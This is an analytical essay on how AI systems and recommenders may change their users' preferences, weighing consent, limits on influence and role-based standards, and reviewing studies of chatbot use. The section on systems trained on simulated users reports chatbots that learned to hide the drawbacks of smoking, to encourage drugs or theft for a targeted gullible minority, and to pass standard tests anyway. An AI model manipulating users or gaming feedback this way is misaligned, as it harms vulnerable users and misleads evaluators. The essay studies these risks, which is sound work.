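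Consent would often separate acceptable influence from manipulation, but a system that can change people's tastes may also be able to change whether they are willing to consent. Zinke's imaginary machine could remove people's wish not to be altered before it altered anything else. The system would therefore have to ask before it had much influence, which is difficult if someone has already used it every day for years. People may also not know what they are agreeing to, just as L. A. Paul argues that people cannot know what being a parent will be like for them until they become one.

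Earlier consent can also conflict with later wishes. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food. The assistant can either keep the promise she asked for or do what she wants now. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health until she eats badly and feels fine about it, which would have horrified her earlier self.

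Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue its best estimate of the user's wellbeing only within limits on how it changes them. They propose five:

- **Inner coherence:** the system should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not regret too much, by the preferences they end up with, how things went.
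- **Bounded influence:** the system should not move preferences too far or too fast compared with a chosen baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment:** when the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The second limit would do little good alone, because the app's user would endorse having seen B twice, and the converted Bob would endorse his conversion. As Harman's examples show, people can reasonably be glad of a choice that was a mistake, and here the system itself makes them glad. The other limits have to exclude such cases. The fourth would probably protect Bob, because conspiracy theories usually involve false beliefs, but it would not protect the app's user, who may have no false beliefs about A or B.

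The third limit is on influence, which Kanwal and Tran measure by the distance between the preferences a person would be expected to have with the system and with the baseline. They limit both this distance at each step and its total over all steps. If we measure distance by adding up the changes in ratings, B moves the user by 8 in one step (3 in the rating of A and 5 in the rating of B), so a limit of 4 per step would rule B out.

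The formula has two odd consequences. Because it adds up the distance at every step, a lasting change uses up more of the allowance than a temporary one. If the baseline is no intervention, an assistant that helped someone stop smoking for good would use far more than one whose help wore off in a week. The formula also compares average preferences. If a system was equally likely to push a user towards either political extreme, his average position might stay the same, and the measured influence would be zero. Designers could fix the second problem by comparing the whole range of likely preferences instead of the average. The first is harder to fix, because a lasting change can be very good or very bad for the user.

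Kanwal and Tran don't claim that these five limits are the only reasonable ones. They leave open how to measure each quantity, how strict to make the limits and which baseline to use. They suggest that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor, who also changes what pupils care about. Designers would have to decide what a good tutor does before they could apply the limit, so choosing the baseline partly means judging which influence is acceptable.

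### Dropping preferences as the target

If so much depends on such judgments, satisfying preferences may be the wrong aim. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the view that an AI system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. They mention changing preferences as one of several problems with this view, along with antisocial preferences and the difficulty of inferring what people want from what they do. They argue that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

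The role an AI system plays explains the difference between Bob and Diana better than any of the eight objectives. A personal trainer's role includes pushing reluctant clients to exercise, within limits, but a news service's role does not include converting its readers. We can make both judgments without deciding whether the earlier or the later self rates things correctly. People already judge teachers, doctors and advertisers by their roles, and they don't expect a good teacher to leave pupils' tastes unchanged.

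We can't tell from a role standard whether the user's life goes better, though. Even if Diana's trainer follows every rule of good training, we can still ask whether Diana is better off for having come to love exercise. Designers may not need an answer if they only want a system that behaves acceptably, but they do if its role is to promote a person's welfare, as it might be for a general assistant or a therapy chatbot. They must then decide again which preferences count, unless the standard relies on a list of things that are good for people whatever they want.

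Another problem is that the people negotiating the standards would presumably include long-time users of the system, and it may have influenced what they find acceptable. Users who had come to love B would be unlikely to vote for a rule against showing it to newcomers, while people who had never seen B might support one.

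## Evidence that AI systems change their users' preferences

How much this matters depends on how far AI systems change what people want. That is hard to determine because people's behavior can change when their preferences haven't. A man who opens an app more often than he did last year may have come to care more about what it shows him, but he may also have learned what it can do or noticed that all his friends now use it.

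### Systems trained on simulated users

The recommender described above, which planned ahead, pushed its simulated users towards a narrow range of tastes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found something similar with chatbots. They repeatedly retrained a small, safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

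In one task, a user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Simulated users who go ahead enjoy it and tend to rate the chatbot more highly for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. In another task, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. Only the first task resembles changing what someone wants, because users in the second already had the desire.

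Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. The retrained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in more safety training improved these scores but did little to change the harmful behaviour.

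The researchers chose how the simulated users would respond, so these experiments show only what training does if users respond that way. Williams and colleagues admit that the smoking task is unrealistic. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because a small minority of real users who reward harmful answers would be enough for a model to learn to give them. This is reasonable, but the simulated minority may have been unusually easy to spot, because the researchers had asked another model to hint in these users' backgrounds that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

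The recommender study also tested whether a model of users, learned from their past choices, could detect a harmful recommender. Carroll and colleagues could check the model's estimates because they had programmed the original users and knew their tastes. For the recommender that planned ahead without a penalty, the model estimated scores of 1.28 by the users' initial tastes and 2.05 by the tastes they would have had after random recommendations. Both true scores were negative. The model still correctly ranked the recommender with the penalty higher, with an estimated total of 14.87 across the three standards, compared with 8.91 for the one without (the true totals were 16.05 and 6.33). A learned model can therefore identify the better of two recommenders while badly underestimating the harm the worse one does. Real people are probably harder to model than these programmed users.

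### What real conversations show

Real users do seem to reward some of the behaviour that worried Williams and colleagues. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. The researchers used versions of Claude to find conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The risk to value judgments came when users handed moral questions over to the chatbot. People asked whether they were in the wrong or whether their partner was abusive, and the chatbot gave a verdict instead of helping them work out what they thought.

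Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on such ratings could therefore encourage the behaviour, though people may sincerely want someone else to decide for them.

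Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret. They found none for value judgments. For actions, they found signs in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500. Typically, a user had sent a partner or relative a message written by the chatbot and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These users' values do not seem to have changed, and they were upset because the message did not express them.

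The lack of evidence for distorted value judgments means little, because the method could detect harm only if users recognised it and said so in the same conversation. It is least likely to detect the largest changes, because someone whose values had completely changed, like Bob after his conversion to conspiracy theories, would have nothing to regret by their new standards.

### Half an hour

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas. In one, a man had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner wanted to live. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each dilemma, so that the researchers could see whether those values changed. The researchers scored how much weight each person gave to personal values, such as success, pleasure and independence,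 compared with social ones, such as tradition, security and caring for others.

Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. Even so, on a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6, those who chatted moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than those who only read. This difference is about a third to a half of the standard deviation of the starting scores. Most of the change came from giving more weight to achievement and power.

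The difference had almost vanished by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot. The median session lasted 29 minutes, so the shift had faded within minutes. The conversations took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than the reading, so some of the shift may have come from the extra time spent on the problem. People's raw ratings of values involving concern for others hardly changed, but their average rating of all values rose, so concern for others fell only relative to that average.

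This change in values resembles a change in hunger more than a change in character, but it could matter a great deal if someone made a lasting decision during the conversation. A person might accept the job in the other city because of a preference that soon fades. They would probably not notice the change, because the chatbots never argued for a side. Participants' ratings of the chatbot did not reliably predict how far their values moved.

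### A month

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI to study longer use. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. At the start and end, the 981 people in the final sample said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human about them. They could say yes to both.

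| Daily conversations | Would choose AI, start | Would choose AI, end | Would choose a human, start | Would choose a human, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Shi and colleagues found that a month of confiding in a chatbot made people want to confide in it, while a month of using it for other things did not. They excluded over half of the more than 2,500 people who enrolled, mostly for missing tasks or surveys. The remaining groups differed by up to 11 points at the start, though the analysis adjusted for this. The final survey came at the end of the 28 days, so it cannot show how long the change lasted. It also recorded what people said they would choose, not whom they turned to.

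The same researchers ran two shorter experiments, in which people discussed an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to either one makes people more likely to choose it again. But by the counts in the paper, about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had preferred AI before they started. So talking to the AI barely changed how many people chose it, while talking to a stranger reduced the share by about 16 percentage points. This before-and-after comparison is rough, because the first question was about an experience the person had just recalled and the second was about a future one.

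These changes may reflect learning more than new tastes. After five minutes with the AI, people rated its emotional support 0.9 standard deviations higher than they had expected to. Those who had originally asked for a human now thought as highly of the AI as those who had asked for it did at the start. If they discovered that the AI was better at giving support than they had assumed, their later preference corrects the earlier one, as it did for the woman who learned about winters in the seaside town.

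Using AI may also make human company less rewarding. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a study with 12 sessions over three weeks, reports this effect for chatbots that flatter their users and agree with them. If this is right, some people may turn to AI because they enjoy human company less than they used to, not because they value AI more. They would resemble the customers who pay more for mouthwash after an advertisement has made them anxious about their breath.

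### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured wanting and liking separately because people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less, as happens in some addictions. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional topics and half British politics.

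The study measured liking by asking people after each conversation to rate how engaging the AI was, from 0 to 100. The warm versions started 11 points ahead of the cold ones but were only 4 points ahead by the twentieth session, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. A developer who relied on first impressions would have overestimated the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold. This mistake may be common, because chatbot developers often train on ratings of single conversations.

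To measure wanting, they asked people each week how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. People who used a warm version were 6 points sadder on average. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all the versions, slightly faster for the warm ones. At the end, people who had used a warm version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future, and people who had discussed emotional topics were 7.5 points more inclined. In a separate experiment, a single conversation had no detectable effect on these intentions a month later.

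The rise in sadness is weaker evidence of craving than it looks, because most of it came in the final week, when people may have been sad about losing the chatbot. If wanting and liking had each drifted up or down at random, about a quarter of people would have come to want the AI more while liking it less, so the 23% that Kirk and colleagues report is about what chance would produce. The comparison between versions is more informative, and it shows that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. The change in people's intentions is better evidence still, because Kirk and colleagues asked about them before and after and assigned the versions at random.

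On average, the warm versions made people want more of something that did them no measurable good or harm. Warm and cold versions had indistinguishable effects on emotional health (a combined measure of mood, anxiety and wellbeing) and on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. The warm versions may still have left people worse off by taking up time they could have spent on something else.

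Not every preference about AI changes so easily. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people what they had written about 22 months earlier on how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. People readily agree with their own words, so this probably overstates how stable their preferences were. Someone can also keep the same general view of how an AI should behave and still come to want it as a friend.

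### Using a product one would rather did not exist

People may even use a product heavily while wishing that nobody could. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, call this a product market trap. Suppose a student rates her life at 0 if Instagram does not exist, at −10 if everyone uses it including her, and at −30 if everyone uses it except her. If each point is worth a dollar to her, she would pay up to $20 to keep her account, and an economist who looked only at that amount would conclude that Instagram benefits her, even though she would also pay up to $10 for it to disappear.

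*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* describes experiments on college students' use of TikTok and Instagram. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, both platforms made students better off. Once the researchers counted the harm of being left out, both made students worse off overall. Students without accounts would have paid $67 for others to deactivate TikTok and $39 for others to deactivate Instagram. Users also valued TikTok 33% more and Instagram 24% more when their peers were on them, according to the paper's summary.

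The student's preferences need not have changed. She may always have ranked a world without Instagram first and being left out last. So the time people spend on a platform doesn't show that its recommendations have changed their tastes, or that they are glad to use it. The experiments tested whole platforms, so they can't separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of having friends there.

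They do make it harder to judge a system against what would have happened without it. "Without Instagram" could mean that the student alone stops using it, which she thinks would be the worst outcome, or that everyone does, which she thinks would be the best. A designer who used the first as the baseline would conclude that the platform helps her.

### What each standard would need

We can think of these results as entries in Bykvist's attitude matrix. The month-long studies asked people at the start and again at the end how they felt at the time, and those answers belong on the diagonal. The off-diagonal entries would show what people thought at the start about the preferences they were going to acquire, and at the end about the ones they had given up. Most of the standards discussed above need those entries too.

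| Standard | What researchers would have to measure | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each period by the attitudes held in it | How people rate their lives at each time, with and without the system | Kirk and colleagues' measures of emotional and social health |
| Initial preferences | What people think beforehand of the life they will go on to lead | Shi and colleagues' opening survey, which asked only whom people would choose |
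| Agreement between earlier and later selves | How people rank both lives, before and after | The social media experiments, which compared a life with the platform and a life without it but not before and after a change in tastes |
| Preferences people would have had anyway | A randomly chosen group without the system | Shi and colleagues' non-personal group, who still used ChatGPT every day |
| An average over a whole life | How strong each preference is on a common scale, and how long it lasts | Rahman and colleagues' third dilemma, which showed how quickly one shift faded |

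The first row is the easiest to fill, but people's ratings of a chatbot don't measure how they rate their lives. Kirk and colleagues' participants found the warm versions more engaging throughout the month, by 7.4 points on average, but were no better off on the measures of health. Applying the diagonal view to the conversation ratings alone would favor the warm chatbot, but applying it to people's ratings of their lives would give no reason to prefer either.

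Regret and endorsement are harder to measure. In Kirk and colleagues' study, 93% of participants said they had enjoyed taking part, but someone can enjoy a month of conversations without being glad that they now want more of them. Before a study, researchers could tell people that some participants come to want AI companionship, and ask how they would feel if that happened to them. Afterwards, they could ask those whose wants had changed whether they were glad, and ask again some months after they stopped having access to the chatbot. Endorsement at that point would be better evidence that the change suited them than endorsement on the last day of the study, because the chatbot would no longer be reinforcing the preference it had helped to create.
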